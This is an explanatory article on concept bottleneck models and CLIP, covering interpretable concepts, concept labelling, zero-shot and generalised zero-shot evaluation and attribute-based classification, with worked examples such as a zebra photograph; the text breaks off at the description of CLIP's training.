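# Concept bottleneck models and CLIP: readable concepts, concept labels and recognition of unseen classes

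## Two kinds of image classifier and the trade-off between them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a list of classes, such as bird species or grades of disease. Most modern classifiers are neural networks that compute the class from the pixels through intermediate numbers that people can't interpret. A concept bottleneck model first scores the picture for properties with ordinary names ("striped", "hooked beak") and then works out the class from those scores alone, so a person can read the scores as the reasons for the decision. CLIP, a model that OpenAI published in 2021, measures how well a picture matches a piece of text, so its user can type in any list of class names and get a classification without training anything.

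A concept bottleneck model can only choose among the classes in its training data, and in its original form it also needs people to label the training pictures with their properties. CLIP has neither restriction, but it returns only a match score, without an explanation. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a choice between interpretability and flexibility, and much recent research tries to achieve both.

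In 2009, researchers built systems for faces and animals that classified images through named properties, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the design with modern networks and gave it its present name. Its motivating example is a radiologist who grades knee arthritis with the help of a model and wants to know whether the grade would still be severe if there were no bone spur in the x-ray. A network that predicts the grade directly from pixels doesn't let the radiologist test this, because it has no separate value for bone spurs to change.

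### One zebra, two routes

In this literature, a concept is a property that people can name and a model scores for an image. It can be a visible feature ("red breast"), a clinical finding ("bone spur") or a short phrase. *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an apple, which a model might identify from "red sphere", "green leaf" and "glossy surface".

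Take a photograph of a zebra, and a concept bottleneck model with three concepts and three classes. The concept predictor, the part that maps an image to concept scores, gives the photograph 0.9 for stripes, 0.8 for hooves and 0.7 for mane. The label classifier, the part that maps concept scores to a class, holds one weight per concept for each class. It multiplies each score by its weight, adds up the products and picks the class with the highest total. With weights made up for the illustration, the sums come out like this:

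| Class | Weight on stripes | Weight on hooves | Weight on mane | Total for this photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 3.3 |
| Horse | −2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.8 + 1.2 + 1.05 = 0.45 |
| Tiger | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1.8 − 1.6 − 0.7 = −0.5 |

Zebra has the highest total, and anyone can see why. The score for stripes supplies more than half of that total and also lowers the horse's. If a person looks at the photograph and decides that the "stripes" are the shadow of a fence, she can set that score to 0 by hand. The totals become 1.5 for zebra, 2.25 for horse and −2.3 for tiger, so the answer changes to horse. Koh and colleagues call this kind of manual correction an intervention.

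The model is f(g(x)), where x is the image, g the concept predictor and f the label classifier. It is called a "bottleneck" model because f receives no information about the image except the concept scores. Koh and colleagues' bird classifier has the same form as the table but is larger, with a single linear layer that maps 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, to 200 species. For knee x-rays, they replaced the weighted sum with a small three-layer network. Its individual weights are harder to interpret, but it still allows interventions.

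Both parts are trained on triples of an image, its concept labels and its class. Concept labels are human annotations of which concepts are present in a training image or hold for a class. The two parts can be fitted to them separately, one after the other, or jointly. Suppose someone later wants to add the okapi, a forest animal with striped legs. The concept scores for an okapi photograph may be good, but the table has no row for okapis, and f has no weights that could turn those scores into the answer "okapi".

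CLIP takes the zebra photograph along a different route. Its image encoder turns the picture into an embedding, which is the vector (an ordered list of numbers) by which a network represents an image or a text. A separate text encoder turns sentences such as "a photo of a zebra" and "a photo of a tiger" into vectors with the same number of entries. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet, so that a picture and a text that belong together get similar vectors. The measure of the match is cosine similarity:

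cos(v, t) = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length one. It equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Real CLIP embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the photograph has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), "a photo of a zebra" has (0.8, 0.6) and "a photo of a tiger" has (1, 0). All three already have length one. The photograph's similarity with the zebra text is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and with the tiger text it is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6, so the classifier chooses zebra. Adding the okapi takes one more line of text and no new training. If the text encoder turns "a photo of an okapi" into (0.28, 0.96), its similarity with the photograph is about 0.94, just below the zebra's.

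CLIP's scores are hard to explain. The zebra score of 0.96 is a sum of two products, 0.48 and 0.48, and has the same form as the sums in the table above. Radford and colleagues likewise describe the text encoder as a network that generates the weights of a linear classifier. But the entries of a CLIP embedding have no names. Nobody can say that the first entry is stripes and the second hooves, so the breakdown doesn't show why the image scored as a zebra. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, call these vectors dense and not easily interpretable, where "dense" means that nearly every entry contributes to every decision.

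### Seen classes, unseen classes and the harmonic mean

The okapi is an unseen class for the bottleneck model in the example. A class is seen if it was among those used to train the component under test, and unseen otherwise. The definition specifies the component because one system can contain several parts with different training histories. In *Zero-Shot Learning*, Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017) found that a standard benchmark listed the zebra among its twelve unseen test classes, even though the network that supplied the image features had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose 1,000 classes included the zebra. Seven of the twelve test classes had this problem. In the benchmarks they examined, every method scored higher on the classes that overlapped with ImageNet than on the rest, and Xian and colleagues drew up new splits to remove the overlap.

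Zero-shot classification means assigning images to classes for which the classifier received no labelled training images. Radford and colleagues use the term more loosely, for performance on whole datasets that were not used to train CLIP. CLIP's training images may still have included the classes in those datasets, and its 400 million pictures from the internet very probably included zebras.

Before CLIP, zero-shot classification usually relied on concepts, then called attributes. One early method, Direct Attribute Prediction, trains a detector for each attribute on photographs of the seen animals. A person then lists the attributes of each unseen animal, and the method picks the animal whose list best fits the detectors' output. It can recognise a zebra without training on photographs of zebras if someone has recorded that zebras are striped and hoofed. A concept bottleneck model is confined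 to its training classes because its label classifier learns its weights from labelled examples of each class, not because it uses named concepts.

Researchers test such systems in two ways. In a zero-shot test, all images come from unseen classes, and the system chooses only among those classes. In a generalised zero-shot test, images come from both seen and unseen classes, and the system chooses among all of them. Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition*, argued for the generalised test because seen classes are often the common ones, and a system in use will keep receiving images of them.

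Their results depend heavily on the choice of test. On a dataset with 40 seen and 10 unseen kinds of animal, a method that builds classifiers for unseen animals from their attributes reached 73.4% accuracy on unseen classes in the zero-shot test. When the seen classes were also available as answers, its accuracy on the same unseen classes fell to 0.4%, because it assigned almost every unseen animal to a seen class. Its accuracy on seen classes was 81.0%. Chao and colleagues trace this to the scores for seen classes, which tend to be higher because their classifiers never had images of unseen classes as counterexamples. Subtracting a constant from every seen-class score reduces the bias, and a larger constant raises accuracy on unseen classes but lowers it on seen ones.

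Since a system can trade one figure for the other, neither means much alone. Averaging them does not help a great deal either. The method just described would get an average of 40.7%, which sounds mediocre when the system is in fact useless on unseen classes. Xian and colleagues therefore use the harmonic mean, written H. For seen accuracy S and unseen accuracy U,

H = 2SU / (S + U).

Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, supply a balanced case. They ran a generalised test on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with 80 classes marked as seen and 20 as unseen. A version of CLIP scored S = 0.680 and U = 0.707:

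H = (2 × 0.680 × 0.707) / (0.680 + 0.707) = 0.693

The ordinary average is almost the same. Now take an invented lopsided system with S = 0.90 and U = 0.10:

H = (2 × 0.90 × 0.10) / (0.90 + 0.10) = 0.18

Here the ordinary average would be 0.50. The harmonic mean, H, is low whenever either accuracy is low, so a system cannot make up for low accuracy on unseen classes with high accuracy on seen ones. For the method that Chao and colleagues tested, H is 0.8%.

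On the 20 unseen classes of ImageNet-100, CLIP scored 0.855 when it chose among only those classes and 0.707 when it chose among all 100. This drop has a different cause from the collapse to 0.4%. Ozdemir and colleagues did not train CLIP itself on the 80 "seen" classes. The split between seen and unseen classes applies to a component they added, so for plain CLIP the harder test differs only in having more wrong answers to choose from.

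### Three things wanted at once

An ideal classifier would give readable reasons, need no concept labels and recognise unseen classes. Readable reasons let a radiologist check or correct a grade. Concept labelling is expensive, and in medicine it requires specialists. For example, radiologists assessed the ten clinical variables that Koh and colleagues used as concepts for the knee x-rays. Recognising unseen classes matters because some species are rare and new products keep appearing, so there will never be labelled photographs of every class.

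There are four main approaches to this trade-off. Koh and colleagues are the main proponents of labelling the concepts by hand and training on the labels. Radford and colleagues represent the approach of using CLIP as it is, with only the image and class names as input. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, use CLIP instead of human annotators to score the concepts, then train a label classifier on those scores. Bhalla and colleagues, Yamaguchi and colleagues, Ozdemir and colleagues and Shi and colleagues take different versions of the fourth approach, which expresses CLIP's own matching of images and class names in terms of concepts, so that new class names still work.

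The third and fourth views produce hybrids of the two original designs, and the hybrids claim different things:

| Approach | Readable reasons | No concept labelling | Recognition of unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original concept bottleneck model | Yes | No | No |
| CLIP as it is | No | Yes | Yes |
| CLIP supplies the concepts, with a trained label classifier | Yes | Yes | No |
| CLIP's own predictions expressed in concepts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

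The "No" in the third row is fairly uncontroversial. Shi and colleagues compared four methods that train a classifier on concepts in this way, including the one by Oikarinen and colleagues, and marked all four as lacking zero-shot generalisation, for the same reason that the okapi is missing from the first table. *Explain via Any Concept* (Tan, 2024) adds that earlier methods of this kind fix the list of concepts once training ends, so a user who wants to add a concept has to train a new model. The "Yes" under concept labelling needs a small qualification, because Post-hoc CBM, another method in this family, needs no concept labels for the task's own images but, as Tan describes it, learns its concepts beforehand from a different dataset.

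The last row lists every advantage and deserves the most caution. Shi and colleagues, for instance, report accuracy 9.84% below CLIP's on average when their model is tested on new datasets without further training. The first column is also less certain than it looks for both hybrid families. A "Yes" there means that the method shows named concepts alongside its decision, but a concept's score may not measure the property it is named after. Even a bottleneck with human labels can suffer from leakage, in which the concept scores carry information about the class that isn't part of what the concepts mean. Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026), in *CHOQOLATE*, point to a more basic fault in scores that come from CLIP, which gives a high score for a cat's tail even to photographs that show only the cat's face.

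## Training on human concept labels, and why the set of classes is then fixed

The most direct way to get a score that measures bone spurs is to train a network on x-rays for which a radiologist has recorded any bone spurs. Koh and colleagues find this most promising in fields like medicine, where practitioners often define a condition by a standard list of findings. Radiologists already use bone spurs and narrowed joint spaces to grade a knee, so nobody has to guess which concepts matter. They also have to look at every training x-ray to grade it, and noting a few findings at the same time may cost less than recruiting more patients.

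### Three ways to train the two parts

Each training example has an image x, human concept labels c and a class or grade y. The loss L_C measures the error in the model's score for one concept against the human label, and L_Y measures the error in the predicted class or grade. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using these losses.

Independent training fits the concept predictor g and the label classifier f separately:

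g minimises Σᵢ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)

f minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ)

Here i runs over the training images and j over the concepts. The formula for f contains no image, because f takes the human concept labels as input during training. At test time, it takes the output of g instead.

Sequential training fits g in the same way, but then fits f to the scores that g actually produces:

f minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

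Suppose, for example, that g gives most red-breasted birds a score of only 0.6 for "red breast". An independently trained f, fitted to labels of 0 and 1, will treat 0.6 as weak evidence, whereas the weights of a sequentially trained f already allow for such scores.

Joint training fits both parts at once, so that errors about the class can change g as well:

f and g minimise Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

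The number λ sets how much concept errors count relative to class errors. As λ approaches zero, the concept labels stop affecting training and the result is an ordinary network, while a very large λ makes joint training approach sequential training. Koh and colleagues tried a range of values and chose 1 for the knees and 0.01 for the birds, which gave the best class predictions while keeping concept accuracy high.

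All three schemes use the same architecture. Koh and colleagues took networks already trained on ImageNet and resized one layer so that it computes exactly one number, called a unit, for each concept. As a control, they trained the same network on class labels alone.

### Results on knees and birds

The knee x-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who have arthritis of the knee or are at high risk of it. The data contain 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit, from 4,172 patients. Radiologists had assessed 18 findings in addition to the grade. Koh and colleagues dropped eight of these, such as cysts, because at least 95% of the x-rays didn't show them. A network had too few positive examples of them to learn from, and including them made the grading worse. The ten remaining concepts are bone spurs at four places in the knee, hardened bone at four places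 and a narrowed joint space at two.

The bird data consist of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, and the concepts are the 112 attributes mentioned earlier. The table gives the errors on test images. For the knee grade, which runs from 0 to 3, this is the root mean square error, roughly the typical distance between the predicted and true grades. For the birds, it is the share of wrong answers.

| Training | Knee grade error | Bird species error | Knee concept error | Bird concept error |
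|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.240 | 0.529 | 0.034 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.243 | 0.527 | 0.034 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.199 | 0.543 | 0.031 |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.175 | 0.680 (probe) | 0.093 (probe) |
| Ordinary network with concepts as a side task | 0.425 | 0.162 | – | – |

On the knee data, the bottleneck does not reduce accuracy. With sequential or joint training, the error is 0.023 of a grade lower than the ordinary network's, a small difference but larger than the variation between repeated training runs. The way the findings were labeled may contribute to this result. Radiologists had not assessed most of the findings for patients who never reached grade 2 in either knee, and the researchers recorded those findings as absent, which builds some of the link between findings and grades into the labels.

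On birds, the bottleneck does reduce accuracy. The jointly trained model has an error rate of 19.9%, against 17.5% for the ordinary network, and the other two schemes have error rates of about 24%. In the last row, the network learns to predict the concepts as a side task but can use anything in the image to identify the species, and it has the lowest error of all. So the concept labels seem to help recognition, and accuracy falls because every decision has to pass through 112 scores.

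The joint model's lead over the sequential one is harder to interpret. Both predict concepts about equally well, but the joint model's error rate on species is four percentage points lower. Joint training may have refined the concept scores in useful ways. Part of the gain may also come from leakage, since the exact size of a score can carry information about the class without changing whether the concept counts as present.

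The probe figures are the table's strongest evidence for using concept labels from the start. A linear probe is a small predictor that predicts a concept from the internal numbers of a trained network. Koh and colleagues fitted one for each concept to the ordinary network. On birds, the probes made nearly three times as many concept errors as the bottleneck models (0.093 against 0.034). Both were trained with the same human labels, so the difference comes from using the labels to train the network itself.

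Error rates make predictors look somewhat better than they are on this dataset, because most attributes are absent from most birds and a predictor can often be right by answering "absent". The F1 score corrects for this by combining the share of reported concepts that are present with the share of present concepts that the predictor reports. The bottleneck models scored 0.92 and the probe 0.77. For knees, the researchers rescaled each concept to a standard deviation of one, so always guessing the average would give an error of about 1. The bottleneck models' error of 0.53 is clearly better, but still far from a perfect reading of an x-ray.

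*Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) compares two ways of detecting attributes from CLIP's image embeddings. One trains a single linear layer on human attribute labels for individual photographs. The other scores each attribute by CLIP's similarity between the image and the attribute's name. The paper reports mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a detector ranks the images that have an attribute above those that lack it. On the bird photographs, the detectors trained on labels scored 61 and CLIP's similarities scored 15 to 16. On SUN, a collection of 14,340 photographs of scenes, the scores were 74 and 30 to 32. Both methods use the same image embeddings, so the embeddings must contain much of the information about attributes such as wing colour, and matching against text fails to extract it.

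Models can show this difference and still have nearly the same class accuracy. Panousis and Marcos also built bird classifiers that select a few concepts for each photograph. In one comparison, the version with concepts trained on human labels reached 69.6% accuracy and the version with CLIP's scores reached 69.7%. According to the annotations, 53% of the concepts selected by the first model were present in the photograph, against 20% for the second. This evidence favors human labels if the reasons for a classification matter. Even with human labels, almost half of the selected concepts were wrong, though annotation errors probably account for some of that.

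### Fewer training images and changed backgrounds

Labels can also make up for a shortage of images. On the knee data, Koh and colleagues' sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training set to match the ordinary network trained on all of it. They analysed a simplified case that suggests why. Suppose that the concepts are linear functions of the inputs plus some noise, and that the target is a linear function of the concepts plus some noise. With d inputs, k concepts, concept noise of variance σ_C² and target noise of variance σ_Y², they compared an independently trained bottleneck with ordinary regression. As the number of training examples grows, the ratio of their excess errors (the errors beyond the noise that no method can remove) is at most

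((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs, a target variance of 1 and a concept variance of 0.1, the bound is 0.11/1.1, so the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the excess error. If the concept labels are as noisy as the target, the bound rises to about a half. The advantage therefore depends on having a small number of concepts that people can label reliably, which describes the knee data better than the bird data. On the bird data, the joint model and the ordinary network were more accurate than the other two bottleneck models at every training set size, and the joint model was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network when data were scarce.

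A further experiment tested whether concepts protect a model against misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own type of background, so that every robin, for example, might appear against the sky. They then shuffled the backgrounds for the test images. The ordinary network's error rate rose to 0.627. The bottleneck models did better, with error rates between 0.482 and 0.496, but still got almost half of the birds wrong. A plausible reason for the improvement is that many species share a concept such as "black wing", so its training images cover many backgrounds, and the background predicts the concept less well than it predicts the species. Koh and colleagues caution that an arbitrary set of concepts would not necessarily help.

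### Why class labels cannot name the concepts

Training a network with a three-unit bottleneck on class labels alone would be much cheaper, but a short piece of algebra shows why we can't rely on the units to mean stripes, hooves and mane.

Write the class totals as W g(x), where W is the table of weights with one row per class and one column per concept. Now take any invertible matrix M, meaning any mixing of the concept scores that can be undone. Then

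(W M⁻¹)(M g(x)) = W g(x)

A model with scores M g(x) and weights W M⁻¹ gives every class the same total as the original model, for every image. The two models therefore make the same predictions and have the same loss on the class labels, so training on those labels can't distinguish them, however many photographs are added.

The zebra from the introduction shows what this means in practice. Its scores were 0.9 for stripes, 0.8 for hooves and 0.7 for mane. Let M replace the first score with the sum of stripes and hooves, and leave the other two alone. The scores become 1.7, 0.8 and 0.7, and the weights change to compensate:

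| Class | Weight on unit 1 (stripes + hooves) | Weight on unit 2 (hooves) | Weight on unit 3 (mane) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3.4 − 0.8 + 0.7 = 3.3 |
| Horse | −2 | 3.5 | 1.5 | −3.4 + 2.8 + 1.05 = 0.45 |
| Tiger | 2 | −4 | −1 | 3.4 − 3.2 − 0.7 = −0.5 |

The totals are unchanged, but hooves now appear to count against the zebra. Someone who labelled the first unit "stripes" because it is high for zebras and tigers would misread the model. Setting that unit to 0 to correct for a fence's shadow would also remove part of the evidence for hooves, and the totals would be −0.1, 3.85 and −3.9 instead of the 1.5, 2.25 and −2.3 from the properly named model.

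The argument doesn't require the label classifier to be a single weighted sum. Koh and colleagues' three-layer network for knees begins with a linear layer, which can also absorb M⁻¹. Preferring models with few non-zero weights doesn't help much either. It rules out many mixtures, but M can still swap two units without changing the number or size of the weights, so class labels don't determine which unit should be named "hooves".

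Concept labels determine what each unit represents because L_C compares each unit with the labels for one concept. A unit that equals stripes plus hooves would fit the stripes labels badly, and training would correct it. In joint training, λ sets the strength of this correction. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint knee model with λ at 0.01 instead of 1, its scores matched the radiologists' concept labels less well. CLIP's text encoder can also supply a target for each unit, without human annotation, but the comparison by Panousis and Marcos shows that such targets can be much less accurate.

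### The cost of labelling, and labels by species

The number of concept labels grows with the number of images times the number of concepts. For some datasets a person can instead fill in one row per class, on the assumption that all members of the class share the same properties. The difference in effort is large:

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Concepts | Labels needed, image by image | Labels needed, class by class |
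|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee x-rays | 36,369 | 4 grades | 10 | 363,690 | not suitable |
| Birds | 11,788 | 200 | 112 | 1,320,256 | 22,400 |
| Animals with Attributes | 30,475 | 50 | 85 | 2,590,375 | 4,250 |

Class-by-class labelling doesn't suit the knees because two knees with the same grade can have different findings, and a radiologist wants to inspect those differences. Someone therefore has to examine each x-ray. In the Osteoarthritis Initiative, two radiologists read every grade and every joint space, and a procedure was in place to resolve important disagreements. Only one reader assessed the bone spurs and hardened bone.

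Small models can need many labels too. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) trained one for *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, a study of how people work with such models. It distinguishes only two species of sparrow by six concepts, and its concept predictor used 28,470 concept labels. They also note that most concept bottleneck models still train on dense concept labels, which record which concepts are present and which are absent in each input.

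The bird photographs came with image-by-image annotations for 312 attributes, nearly 3.7 million entries in all. The annotations were noisy because each came from a single crowdworker who wasn't a bird expert, and one worker might call a belly red where another called it reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If annotators marked more than half of the crows as having black wings, every crow received the label "black wings". They then kept only the attributes that at least ten species shared, which left 112.

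The vote removes many mistakes and also changes what the labels describe. After it, a concept label depends on nothing but the species. If T is the table of 200 species by 112 attributes, then the label for concept j in image i is

cᵢⱼ = T(yᵢ, j)

where yᵢ is the species in the image. A brown female gets the label "black wings" if most photographs of her species show black males. A bird with its belly hidden behind a branch still gets a belly colour. Koh and colleagues acknowledge both problems and consider the approximation mostly true for this dataset.

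The equation also weakens the evidence from the low concept error. A network could achieve zero concept error by recognising the species and reproducing its row of the table, without measuring any colour. The reported error of 0.034 is compatible with real detectors for wing colour and beak shape, with this shortcut, or with a mixture of both. The experiment with changed backgrounds doesn't distinguish between these explanations either, because it used the same 200 species for training and testing. Testing on photographs of new species would, because the network would have no row to reproduce for them.

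### Why a new class has no place in the label classifier

Koh and colleagues' bird classifier can only return one of its 200 species names, even when the photograph shows another species and the concept scores are good. The zebra table in the introduction has the same gap, since it has no row for okapis. The knee model returns only a number on the arthritis scale, so it cannot report a broken kneecap.

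One might try to reserve an empty row for a new class before training. But the usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, changes the weights of class k after each training image in proportion to

−(p_k − t_k) g(x)

where p_k is the probability that the model gives to class k, and t_k is 1 if the image shows that class and 0 if it doesn't. Without any okapi photographs, t_k is 0 for the okapi every time. The change is then −p_k g(x), which can only lower the okapi's weights when concept scores lie between 0 and 1. Training would teach the model that nothing is an okapi.

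More than a decade before Koh and colleagues' paper, researchers were getting weights for unseen classes from written descriptions instead of labelled photographs.

### Attribute lists instead of training photographs

Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, classified animals for which their system had no training images. They assembled a dataset, Animals with Attributes, of more than 30,000 pictures of 50 kinds of animal, and combined it with an existing table of 85 attributes per animal. The dataset's download page at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA, 2009) traces the table to a 1991 paper in *Cognitive Science*. People had described the animals for an entirely different purpose, but the system could still use their descriptions to classify images.

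Their main method was Direct Attribute Prediction, which the introduction described in outline. From the attribute detectors' outputs for a new image x, it chooses the class c with the highest value of

∏ₘ p(aₘᶜ | x) / p(aₘᶜ)

The product runs over the attributes m. The entry aₘᶜ in the class's row of the table is 1 if the animal has attribute m and 0 if it lacks it. The numerator is the detector's probability for that entry, given the image. The denominator is how common that entry is among the training classes, so a match on a rare attribute counts for more than a match on a common one.

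Suppose that the training animals are horse, donkey, tiger, wolf and bear. One in five has stripes, and two in five have hooves and a mane. The unseen candidates are zebra, cow and leopard, and somebody has written a row of three entries for each. A zebra photograph again gets 0.9 for stripes, 0.8 for hooves and 0.7 for mane:

| Unseen class | Row (stripes, hooves, mane) | Calculation | Product |
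|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 1, 1, 1 | (0.9/0.2) × (0.8/0.4) × (0.7/0.4) | 15.75 |
| Cow | 0, 1, 0 | (0.1/0.8) × (0.8/0.4) × (0.3/0.6) | 0.125 |
| Leopard | 0, 0, 0 | (0.1/0.8) × (0.2/0.6) × (0.3/0.6) | 0.02 |

The answer is zebra, although no detector was trained on a zebra. Adding the okapi would take one more row and no new images. *Attribute-Based Classification for Zero-Shot Learning of Object Categories* (Lampert, 2013) likewise describes detecting new classes from their attributes without a new training phase.

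The product looks different from the weighted sums of a concept bottleneck model, but taking logarithms turns it into one. Write pₘ for the detector's probability that attribute m is present, and πₘ for the share of training classes that have the attribute. Every class then shares a common term, which doesn't affect the ranking, and what remains is

Σₘ aₘᶜ sₘ(x), with sₘ(x) = log(pₘ / (1 − pₘ)) − log(πₘ / (1 − πₘ))

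For the zebra photograph, the three values of s are 3.58, 1.79 and 1.25. The zebra's total is their sum, 6.63, while the cow's total is 1.79 and the leopard's is 0. These totals come from a linear label classifier whose weights for each class are the zeros and ones in that class's description. Direct Attribute Prediction therefore has nearly the same form as the bird model of Koh and colleagues, except that a person writes its weights, whereas the bird model's weights are learned from labelled photographs.

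### Detectors that fail on new combinations

A hand-written row is not enough, because the detectors also have to work on animals outside the training set. In the example, the training animals with hooves are exactly those with manes, so the two attributes have identical labels. A "mane" detector that responds to hooves therefore labels every training animal correctly, and the concept loss doesn't penalize it.

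Given a photograph of a cow, accurate detectors might return 0.1 for stripes, 0.9 for hooves and 0.1 for mane. The product is then 3.8 for cow and 0.28 for zebra. If the mane detector has learned to detect hooves instead of manes, it returns 0.9 for mane. This raises the zebra's product to 2.5 and lowers the cow's to 0.42, so the system reports a zebra.

Real datasets have many more attributes and classes, so few attributes will coincide this exactly. But when all images of a class share the same labels, the number of distinct combinations is still limited. The bird photographs contain at most 200 combinations of the 112 attributes, and the 40 training animals have at most 40 combinations of 85. Attributes that partly overlap can lead to the same mistake. Panousis and Marcos point to earlier work on attributes in which detectors scored well on localised or non-visual traits by using correlated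 cues in the surroundings. A detector could learn a habitat attribute from the background, but that cue would be misleading for an unseen animal photographed in a zoo.

### Results on unseen animals

Xian and colleagues retested Direct Attribute Prediction in their benchmark of zero-shot methods. With older, hand-designed image features, it identified 41.4% of the images from ten unseen animals, where guessing would give 10%. Features from a modern neural network raised this to 57.1%. However, six of the ten test animals, including the leopard and the pig, overlapped with ImageNet as described earlier, and the method scored 44.1% on a split without this overlap. On 50 unseen bird species it scored 40.0%, where guessing would give 2%.

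These figures are well above chance, so human-named concepts carry over to classes without training images. The detectors can't all work by recognizing a training species and inferring its concepts. But the accuracy is modest, and it was measured on the easier kind of test, where only unseen classes are possible answers.

In the generalised test, the method recognises almost no unseen classes. On Animals with Attributes, its accuracy was 0.0% on unseen animals and 88.7% on seen ones, so the harmonic mean H is also 0. Xian and colleagues collected a second set of images of the same 50 animals, and accuracy on the unseen ones was again 0.0%. For birds, accuracy was 1.7% on unseen species and 67.9% on seen ones.

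The zebra example suggests how a system can do reasonably well when only unseen classes are candidates but fail when seen classes are included. Suppose the stripes detector learned from tigers and works poorly on black and white fur, so it gives the zebra photograph only 0.15. Among the three unseen classes, zebra still wins, with 2.6 against 1.1 for the cow, because hooves and mane are enough to tell it apart. But the horse's row differs from the zebra's only in the entry for stripes, so if the horse is included, the error in that one detector is enough to make it win with 3.7. An unseen animal often resembles a seen one, and the detectors have been fitted closely to the seen animal's photographs. Xian and colleagues therefore describe the seen classes as distractors.

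Later methods used the same attribute tables with more success. Akata, Perronnin and colleagues (2013), in *Label-Embedding for Attribute-Based Classification*, dropped the separate detectors. Their method learns a matrix W that maps image features into the space of attributes, and it scores class y by

F(x, y) = θ(x)ᵀ W φ(y)

where θ(x) is the vector of image features and φ(y) is the class's row in the attribute table. Training adjusts W so that the correct class ranks above the wrong ones. In the benchmark this method, which Xian and colleagues call Attribute Label Embedding, did better than Direct Attribute Prediction on animals and birds in both kinds of test:

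| Test | Direct Attribute Prediction | Attribute Label Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Ten unseen animals, clean split | 44.1% | 59.9% |
| 50 unseen bird species, clean split | 40.0% | 54.9% |
| Animals, generalised: unseen / seen / H | 0.0% / 88.7% / 0.0% | 16.8% / 76.1% / 27.5% |
| Birds, generalised: unseen / seen / H | 1.7% / 67.9% / 3.3% | 23.7% / 62.8% / 34.4% |

Xian and colleagues concluded that methods of this type have an advantage over independent attribute detectors, although they still mislabelled most images of unseen classes in the generalised test.

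The improvement reduces readability. The vector θ(x)ᵀ W has one entry per attribute and looks like a list of concept scores, but it is trained only to rank classes correctly, and no entry is compared with a concept label. The fixed attribute table rules out some, but not all, of the mixing that made class labels useless for naming concepts. With 40 training animals and 85 attributes, the class totals depend on at most 40 independent combinations of the 85 scores, so the scores can vary in at least 45 other directions without changing any total. Panousis and Marcos observe that, in this line of research, improving class accuracy often reduced accuracy on individual attributes.

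### What it takes to add a class

A concept bottleneck model could use attribute lists to add new classes quite easily if its two parts were trained independently. In that case, f is trained only on concept labels and classes. For the birds, those labels come from a table with one row per species, so the training data for f contain at most 200 different rows. Someone could add a new species by describing it in row 201 and refitting f, without changing g or using any photographs of the new bird. Sequential and joint training don't allow this, because they fit f to scores that g computes from images of each class. Koh and colleagues tested their models only on the species they had trained on, so the accuracy of such an extension is unknown, and the results of Direct Attribute Prediction give reason for caution.

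A model can thus recognize classes outside its training set if a person describes them. An expert can reasonably answer 112 yes-or-no questions per species for a handful of rare birds, but not for large and open-ended sets of classes. Xian and colleagues had to leave Direct Attribute Prediction out of their tests on the full ImageNet collection of 21,000 classes because nobody had written attribute lists for all of them. Some later methods get the descriptions from a text encoder, which needs only the name of the class.

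## Why CLIP recognises new classes and why its decisions are hard to read

CLIP's text encoder replaces a hand-written attribute list, because it turns the name of a class directly into the weights for recognising it. People who see no need for a concept bottleneck start from this fact. Koh and colleagues' bird classifier also lost accuracy because it passed every decision through a fixed list of properties, and CLIP avoids this loss.

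### Matching captions to pictures

Radford and colleagues gathered their 400 million pairs by searching for pictures whose accompanying text contained one of 500,000 terms. The terms included every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. They kept at most 20,000 pairs per term, which prevented common subjects from filling the collection.

Radford and colleagues first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption, which is hard because people write very different things next to similar pictures. The network learned to recognise ImageNet's classes three times more slowly than a simpler one that predicted only which words appeared, not their order. They then switched to a matching task, in which the network only has to find the caption that belongs to each picture. This made learning another four times as efficient.

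Each training step uses a batch of N = 32,768 pairs. The image encoder computes a vector for every picture and the text encoder one for every caption, all scaled to length one. The cosine similarities of every picture with every caption fill a square table of just over a billion entries. The entry sᵢⱼ is the similarity of picture i with caption j, so the true pairs lie on the diagonal. A formula called the softmax converts each row of the table into probabilities:

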